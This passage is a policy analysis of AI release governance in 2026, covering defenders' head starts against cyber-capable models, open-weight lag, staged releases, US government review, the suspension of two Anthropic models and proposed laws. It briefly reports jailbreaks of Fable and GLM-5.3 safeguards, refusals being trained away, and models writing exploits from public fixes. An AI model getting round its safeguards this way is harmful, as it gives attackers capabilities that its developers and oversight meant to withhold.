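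Open-weight models can now do some of this too. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. For six releases of the browser, the model produced attacks that needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each.

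If attackers can read a fix this way, the exposure in the example starts when the fix appears on day 40. The average exposure is then 30 days, even if the head start lasts 80 or 100 days. So once fixes are public, installing them faster can protect more systems than restricting the strongest model for longer.

### When the Mythos head start ended

Several events could count as the end of the head start that began with Mythos Preview. The table gives the number of days from the announcement on 7 April.

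| Date in 2026 | Day | Event | Who could use the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 16 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | The public, behind safeguards |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | The public, behind filters |
| 26 June | 80 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol | Selected partners |
| 9 July | 93 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol generally | The public, behind safeguards |
| About 28 August | 143 | Z.ai's planned date for GLM-5.3's weights | Anyone with enough hardware |
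| 4 November | 211 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | Anyone with enough hardware |

A filtered release ends the head start only for attackers who can get past the filters, and a limited preview doesn't end it for the public, so the 80 days in the worked example is a pessimistic figure. Epoch AI reports that sceptics about Mythos point to GPT-5.5, which was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but led to no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but the lack of a catastrophe could also mean that safeguards worked or that attackers were slow to adapt.

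The open-weight releases are better candidates. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing had given defenders a head start of less than six months, but that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that this may date their arrival slightly too early, so five to seven months is a fair estimate of the time until a comparable model without effective restrictions appears.

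The head start also began on different dates for different organisations. Many launch partners had the model several weeks before 7 April, so theirs was longer. The roughly 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had 87 days until Z.ai's planned date, and everyone else had to wait for the patches.

Forecasts of how soon competitors would catch up were poor. After Mythos Preview was announced, the Council on Foreign Relations relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months from a model with comparable hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after the announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. A defender who had planned on six months would then have relied heavily on OpenAI's safeguards.

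In late October, the AI researcher Lambert described a wave of critical flaw disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October" in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to patch the internet. The disclosures show that flaws were becoming known quickly, but they don't establish how many of them attackers had found first, or whether open-weight models were responsible.

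### Why one matching score is not enough

GPT-5.6 Sol matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third as much output. But in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete one. OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks from start to finish.

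GLM-5.3's results depend even more on the test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports Z.ai's own scores:

| Model | CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | ExploitBench (writing attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |

Judging by CyberGym alone, the head start would seem to have ended with GLM-5.3, but the model was still far behind on ExploitBench. In tests by the security laboratory Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading models did better.

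Headlines can overstate how closely one model matches another. SecureWorld's *Alert* said that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding", and argued that this weakened the case for restricting Mythos. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in July that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

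Even a score on a single test can mislead, because some tests give credit for partial progress. In CAISI's evaluation, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which counts milestones on the way to a working attack. But Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. With their safeguards off, the most capable closed models reached it on about 20.

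### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model on the day of its release, find the first closed model that did as well, and count the time between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to a general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's general index. The online post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, including eight whose questions aren't public.

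Other estimates cover only cyber capabilities. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a cyber version of Epoch's index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for its reports *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and, in December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

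| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around spring 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 8–10 months on private ones, 4–6 on public ones |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and older American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
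| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6–7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 64 days when the weights came out |
| 8 December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated networks | About 5 months behind Claude Mythos 5 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to have been about two months behind in general ability but five months behind in attacking networks. The cyber estimates are the relevant ones for a head start in security. If only an open-weight release could end that head start, the illustrative 100 days of repairs would fit within a four-month lag but not a 64-day one.

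Developers can train on material similar to public tests, which makes a model look better than it is on unfamiliar work. According to the post on 17 benchmarks, public tests understated the gap by almost half. AISI's July estimate probably overstates the gap, because the institute did not try to tune the open models to do well on its tests. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders, which makes attacks easier for every model.

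Open-weight models are not clearly catching up. AISI measured a gap of 6–10 months for models released from January to September 2025, so 4–7 months was an improvement, but its December results suggest that the gap has since broadly held. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives an average general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The lag also grows between releases, because the existing model stays the same as time passes. Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at 64 days on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December.

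These figures count from a closed model's public release, but a head start begins when the first selected users get access. If a developer gives defenders a model two months before the public, and an open-weight equivalent follows four months after the public release, the defenders have a six-month head start. Anyone who downloads the weights also needs equipment to run them. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year, so casual attackers may get this capability later than criminal groups that can rent servers.

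A trailing model can be more dangerous if it is cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model on this test. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which may partly make up for DeepSeek's lower success rate.

### Leaks

A leak can end a head start long before competitors catch up. Stable Diffusion's developer lost control of the release schedule when the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. Most organisations take longer than that to install a patch. Solaiman warned that giving selected people downloadable weights is an unreliable way to limit access, because researchers share files with colleagues and the developer can't monitor every copy.

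The early disclosure of Mythos in March 2026 was much less serious. It revealed that the model existed and that Anthropic planned to give it to security organisations first, but it did not give outsiders the model, so L in the inequality did not change. Such a leak may encourage competitors and attackers, but it also gives defenders some extra warning.

A model on the developer's own servers can still leak in other ways. OpenAI's April plan lists theft, insiders and distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's answers. Each organisation with access also adds to the risk that an attacker gets into an account. If each of 200 organisations had a 0.1% chance of such a break-in during the head start, the chance of at least one would be about 18%.

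### Staging open weights

Developers of open-weight models can create a short head start by running the model on their own servers before they publish the weights. They can also delay the whole release. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in June 2025 and again in July, when Altman said it needed more safety tests, then released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August. The delay gave OpenAI time to consider what people might do with the model once they could remove its safeguards. It didn't hold back a new level of general capability, because OpenAI's o3, which was already available through its API, scores 147 in Edwards and Emberson's data, while gpt-oss-120b scores about 141.

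Z.ai used a hosted stage for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, and would give selected security partners access in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Moonshot followed a similar schedule with Kimi K3.1 Pro, releasing it on 23 October and publishing the open weights 12 days later, on 4 November.

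Two weeks is long enough to run tests and cancel publication if they go badly, but too short to repair much software. In the illustrative example, a 14-day head start cuts average exposure from 70 days to 56. Z.ai would have had to keep the weights private until late November to cover the full 100 days.

A developer also can't rely on safeguards it adds during the wait, because people who have the weights can often train away a model's refusals. GLM-5.3 was trained to refuse some requests and had systems to screen requests and monitor its work, but critics told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that such protections are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with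 GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so its comparison needs some caution, but AISI independently found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

Z.ai argued that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too, not just a few customers of closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a case that supports this, in which Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. The article also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who objects that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Open weights thus help capable defenders that the access programmes left out, but do little for organisations already struggling to install patches.

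## Government review before release

No US law requires a developer to get federal permission before releasing a frontier model, but in June 2026 the government intervened in two launches. It caused Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of customers, which delayed the public launch by 13 days.

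### The voluntary testing agreements

Federal testing of new models grew out of promises by their developers. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the Biden administration got leading developers to commit in 2023 to testing their systems before public release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The institute could test a model and tell the developer what it found, but the developer still decided whether to launch it.

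More companies joined later. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by late June 2026, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review, and the White House was publicly urging Meta to do the same. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent, but Levi and colleagues consider its role in testing more institutionalised than anything in the American system.

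### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a more formal process. It introduced the term "covered frontier model" for a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The process has four steps:

1. Agencies build a classified set of tests and decide how well a model must do on them to count as covered.
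2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

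The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", so the definition will come from the classified tests. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

The government deliberately put the NSA in charge. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that the NSA is an intelligence agency and that a civilian body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could have made the decision instead. The NSA knows more than almost anyone about breaking into computers, but it isn't used to explaining its decisions to the public. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, points out that developers will see test results only "as appropriate", that the government has no deadline for responding to them, and that they would struggle to challenge a decision based on a secret test.

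The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Public release comes later, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. If the government takes 30 days and the partners then have the model for another 30, the public gets it 60 days after the review began.

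An earlier draft, from May, gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. OpenAI released its main models about 56 days apart in 2026. At that pace, a 90-day review of one model would have overlapped with the review of the next by 34 days. A 30-day review can finish before the next one starts, and it may not delay the release at all if the government tests the model during the developer's own final tests.

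The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing a model. But Levi and colleagues suggest that a company that declines to take part could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or in being chosen as a trusted partner for other models. Wilson Sonsini adds that this provision does not mention export controls, and that a model the NSA has singled out for its hacking ability is an obvious candidate for them.

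### A framework the public cannot read

The 60 days ended on 1 August. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described weeks of uncertainty about how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would really be voluntary. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

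The next day, officials went through the framework in Washington with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the administration had not said when companies would start using the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

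Keeping the tests secret makes sense because developers can train on published questions and attackers could use a list of what the NSA considers dangerous. But the government could publish the procedure, including how long a review takes, who can appeal and what happens after a bad result, without revealing any test questions. Currently, the companies at the August meeting know the procedure, but their customers, smaller competitors and foreign governments do not.

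### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Both of the June cases happened before the framework existed, and neither followed the steps in the order.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations | |
| 12 June | Receives a government directive and disables both models | |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 partly returns | Begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
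| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the restrictions on both models | |
| 9 July | | Releases GPT-5.6 generally |

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models. According to the statement and Fortune (2026), this included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic said it could ensure compliance only by switching off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the directive left developers and their customers to consider whether they should check the nationality of the people using their AI.

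The letter cited national security but gave no specific reason. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The fullest public account of the grounds comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making them look weak. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic watched a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws, and found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could identify them without a jailbreak.

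Anthropic defended itself by distinguishing between two kinds of jailbreak. It said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. It also said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which get some forbidden help in particular circumstances. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models altogether.

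Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. In ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Stamos says almost nobody in the security industry believed the government's action had a factual basis. He called it "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the government wanted to beat China. Amazon is a major backer of Anthropic, so its research isn't fully independent, but Stamos was speaking for a broad group of critics.

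The government's underlying worry was more reasonable than the evidence Anthropic describes. Fable is Mythos with filters, so a universal jailbreak would have been a strong reason to act quickly, but what Anthropic describes is far from a universal jailbreak.

Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. They restrict access by nationality, but a jailbreak is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. The directive took the models away from Anthropic's foreign staff, which could only make the filter harder to fix. A directive aimed at the danger would have required Anthropic to fix the filter or switch off the affected abilities for all users.

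Government testing before the launch did not prevent any of this. Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable's release it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, which together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. A different part of the US government took Fable off the market three days after its release.

After two weeks of negotiation, Mythos 5 became available again to some users on 26 June. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. That allowed Fable 5 to return. Forlini writes that the government had first worked with Anthropic to strengthen security. If the changes were substantial, the original complaint may have had more merit than Anthropic acknowledged.

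### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

OpenAI negotiated with the government before the launch and showed it the company's plans and the models' abilities. Sam Altman spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days before the announcement. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview through its API and its coding product, Codex, for about 20 customers, whom it did not name.

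Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing these customers. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News says the Trump administration approved them, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. A company that only informs officials of its first customers still controls its own launch. Requiring government approval would be close to requiring a licence, which the June order had ruled out less than four weeks earlier.

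OpenAI's own safety policy did not require such a narrow initial release. The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three new models, below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It said it wanted a phased release anyway because tests can't capture every way people might use a model. But it objected to the government's role in this one, writing that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the users and defenders who need them. OpenAI accepted the preview as the quickest route to a general release, which followed on 9 July.

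Google seems to have learned from both cases. When it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on 21 July, it said the government had already had access to the model.

### What customers lost

Fable's customers lost the model for at least 18 days. Most had used it for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. They could also go back to an older Claude model. The organisations with Mythos 5 arguably lost more, because they were still finding and fixing flaws, and two or three weeks is a substantial part of a head start that lasted five to seven months at most.

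The wait for GPT-5.6 was shorter, but the preview also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, that raised no new concerns. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5, which had been public since April, at half the price. A company that was spending $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 and could have switched to Terra at once would have missed about $65,000 in savings during the 13-day delay. Restricting only Sol would have avoided this with no obvious loss of security, since anyone could already use a model about as capable as Terra.

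Foreign customers had an additional reason to worry. On a Friday evening in June, they lost access to a model they were already using, because of their nationality. GovAI found that data protection law had delayed some releases in Europe in earlier years, but those delays had usually affected models that customers did not yet have. A bank in Frankfurt that builds a service on an American model now has to plan for losing access to it, and would be sensible to keep a second supplier ready.

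### What the administration, the companies and Congress want

The administration says it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, a case the vice president made on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

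Some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the scrutiny. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and alarmed everyone by telling officials he had created a cyber weapon. Sacks conceded that there was "some truth" in the warning. His complaint is partly fair, because a company that announces in April that its model is too dangerous for the public should expect officials to be nervous about a public version in June. But the warning gave banks and software makers time to prepare, and punishing a developer for giving it would discourage others from giving similar warnings.

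Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but only under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. In October it proposed a draft bill to Congress, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* gives the same test.

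Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer regularly. They would have 72 hours to report any such risk they found. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. That condition would reduce the conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient.

The test would have protected Fable in June, because a jailbreak that finds a few minor, known flaws does not threaten a billion dollars' worth of damage. The draft would therefore give the government a new power in extreme cases while making it harder to do what it had just done to Anthropic. A disinterested legislator might well choose a lower threshold than Anthropic, which had been directly affected. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

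Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed a much stricter system in September 2025. Their bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A mandatory programme would treat all developers alike, unlike the improvised restrictions of June, and would give the government the power over ordinary releases that Trump's order disclaims. Amodei was still asking Congress for a law of any kind on 1 December, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

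### What the EU, California and New York require at release

Three other sets of rules deal with release more openly, and all depend on documents. The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 details how developers can meet them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

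| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | A safety framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market | A published safety framework | A published safety framework |
| At release | A report on the model's risks and safeguards, sent to the EU's AI Office | A public report on the model, with a summary of its risk assessment | Much the same as California |
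| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

None of these rules makes a developer wait for an official to approve a model. The two-week period in the EU code applies to the framework, a general document that a developer writes once and then updates, so it rarely delays an established company. If a developer acting in good faith can't finish its report on a new model in time, it can send the AI Office an interim version and take up to 15 more working days.

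The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass a certain amount of training computation. For a large model, that can be well before release. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model after release. The US government did the equivalent with export controls, but the Commission's power comes with a published procedure.

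New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. Anthropic's draft bill also borrows from SB 53, which uses the same figures, $1 billion and 50 people, to define catastrophic risk. California uses them to decide what a developer must assess and report, while Anthropic's bill would use them to decide what the government can stop. A threshold that is reasonable for reporting may be too high for government intervention, because writing a report costs much less than discovering a billion-dollar risk after the release.

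The state laws and the EU code cover more dangers than Trump's order does, and outsiders can read them. But a developer can comply fully with them and still release a dangerous model, provided it has described the danger. The review under Trump's order could in principle catch such a model before release, but only if the danger involves cybersecurity and the developer agrees to take part.

### Amodei's proposed wait

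These rules all focus on outsiders' access to a model. Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law that addresses what developers do with their models internally. It would have five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

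The best-known part is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent a runaway process in which each model quickly builds a better successor and people can't keep up. If a new model can help its developer produce a successor in 60 days, the developer completes about six generations a year without a wait. A 75-day wait lengthens each cycle to 135 days and reduces the total to fewer than three generations a year. The slowdown would be smaller in practice, since staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

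Making a company wait to use its best model for research would not delay the model's release, and might encourage it, because the company would have less reason to keep the model to itself. Under the June order, by contrast, the government can spend up to 30 days examining a covered model before release, and nothing in the order stops the developer from using the model to build a better one during that time.

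A company could avoid a wait that applied only to "much stronger" models by dividing a large jump into several internal models, none of them much stronger than the last. To prevent this, a law would have to compare each model with the last one that went through the full wait, and Congress would have to choose a measure of strength that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to an Axios report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes companies bending regulation to their advantage, typically by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Sacks had made the same objection to Anthropic's draft bill in October, in more detail. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill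 counts any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier, and that Sacks warned it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

He has a point about the threshold, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed number of operations therefore covers more companies each year. California sets its threshold ten times higher and adds the revenue test, and Congress could do the same. The charge is also plausible for audits and resident evaluators, which a company with billions in revenue can afford more easily than a start-up can.

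The argument is much less convincing about the wait. A rule that applies only to models much stronger than their predecessors would mostly restrict the companies that have such models, which in late 2026 meant Anthropic and OpenAI. A company a few months behind might catch up while the leaders waited. Anthropic would still benefit in one way, because a legal wait would also restrict OpenAI, so Anthropic could slow down without losing its place to OpenAI. But this is the usual argument for safety laws in competitive industries, and it is hard to see how the wait would leave smaller companies worse off.

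Terry writes that Amodei's proposals were not well received outside Anthropic. Other large companies did want some limits, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that leaders of several developers spoke out on the same day. The thresholds OpenAI proposes depend on evidence of adequate safeguards, whereas the wait Amodei proposes ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone has found a problem. A fixed wait is easier to enforce and plan around, but it is also easier to let pass without useful review.

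### Whether review makes release dates more predictable

A long review need not make a release date uncertain. What makes it uncertain is a review whose length nobody knows. Suppose that a developer has a covered model ready on 1 March and would otherwise release it to the public that day:

| Review | Possible dates of public release |
|---|---|
| None | 1 March |
| Exactly 30 days, no partner stage | 31 March |
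| Up to 30 days, no partner stage | 1 to 31 March |
| Up to 30 days, then a partner stage of unknown length | Any date from 1 March |

A review of exactly 30 days delays the model's release without making the date less certain. If the developer announces when the review starts, customers also get a month's notice that they wouldn't otherwise have had. The June order corresponds to the last row of the table. Customers also can't tell beforehand which models the order will cover, because the threshold is secret.

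In June 2026, government involvement made releases less predictable. Officials withdrew one model after its launch without publishing their reasons, and OpenAI could say only that GPT-5.6 would reach the public "in the coming weeks". The delay was modest, at 13 days. GPT-5.6 became generally available 77 days after GPT-5.5, and 64 of those days had passed before the preview began, though negotiations with the government may have taken up some of those 64 days too.

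By September, government review may no longer have had much effect on release dates. Government agencies helped test GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI still released it after its usual interval. But this is only one launch, and OpenAI had delayed parts of its work on Astra for its own reasons, so any effect of the government's tests would be hard to see. Another withdrawal is also possible even after a smooth launch, because the Commerce Department can still use export controls against a model that has passed every voluntary test.

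The government could remove much of the remaining uncertainty by publishing a maximum length for the whole process, including the partner stage, and by letting developers announce when a review begins. The drawback is that competitors, investors and attackers would learn from such an announcement that a model with unusual hacking abilities was about a month away. But hospitals and banks, which are now usually the last to find out, would learn this at the same time.

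## Advance notice of launches, changes and retirements

Developers usually warn customers weeks or months before they retire a model, but they often announce a new one on the day it comes out. Long notice is of limited use if the announcement is vague, easy to withdraw or known only to a few people.

Different users also need different information. A bank that knows the launch date can schedule staff to check the new model, though they can't start until they have access to it. A school mainly needs to know what the model will be able to do, and can plan without the exact date.

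### Ways to announce a launch

A developer can choose among four kinds of notice, or combine them:

| Kind of notice | What people learn | Who learns it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | The date, but not what the model can do | Everyone | Pressure to launch before the model is ready |
| Minimum notice period | That a launch is at least a set number of days away | Everyone | Competitors get the same warning |
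| Confidential briefing | Plans and abilities, sometimes in detail | Selected governments and companies | Everyone else stays unprepared |
| Capability forecast | What coming models will probably be able to do | Everyone | The forecast may be wrong or have no date |

Frontier developers have mostly given advance notice by sharing their plans with governments or by forecasting a model's capabilities. OpenAI, for example, showed the US government its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch. On 7 August 2026, it publicly warned about GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, 27 days before the first outsiders could use the model. A hospital could have used those weeks to speed up its patching, even without knowing the launch date.

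Forecasts of competitors' progress are less reliable, as OpenAI showed by matching Claude Mythos Preview months earlier than expected.

Promising a firm release date early tends to leave the finished model waiting longer. For example, a developer might expect to finish a model in 60 days, with a standard deviation of 15 days. To be 95% sure of meeting its promised date, it must name one 85 days away, and the finished model will then wait about 25 days on average. If the developer instead announces the date only ten days before the expected finish, when the standard deviation has shrunk to 3 days, it can name a date 15 days away with the same confidence, and the average wait falls to 5 days.

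A sensible compromise is for developers to describe the model's likely abilities months ahead, give a rough launch window, and announce the date once the final tests are nearly complete.

### What patch day and central banks do differently

Since October 2003, Microsoft has released most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of each month. Companies plan their testing and restarts around that day. Microsoft doesn't promise how many flaws it will fix, so a fix that isn't ready can wait until the next month. It can also release an urgent fix early, as it did in March 2021, when attackers were already breaking into Exchange email servers.

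Central banks also set dates for decisions without committing to a result. The US Federal Reserve publishes the dates of its eight regular meetings a year well in advance. It often leaves interest rates unchanged, so officials face little pressure to act just because a meeting is scheduled. Statistical offices also announce release dates in advance. Those in Britain publish a 12-month calendar and normally confirm the exact day at least four weeks ahead. They release the figures to everyone at the same time, because a trader who saw them early could profit.

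People still rely on these two calendars because exceptions are rare and have obvious causes. The Federal Reserve cut rates twice outside its schedule in March 2020, and a US government shutdown delayed the September 2025 jobs report by 48 days.

An AI developer could set a monthly release day and launch only what has passed its safety review by then. That would suit small updates, price changes and retirements, which are fairly predictable. It would suit flagship models less well, because nobody knows in advance how good a trained model will be or how long its problems will take to fix. For example, GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025. Investors would also notice a missed flagship launch far more than a patch day with fewer patches, so staff might be tempted to cut tests short to meet the date.

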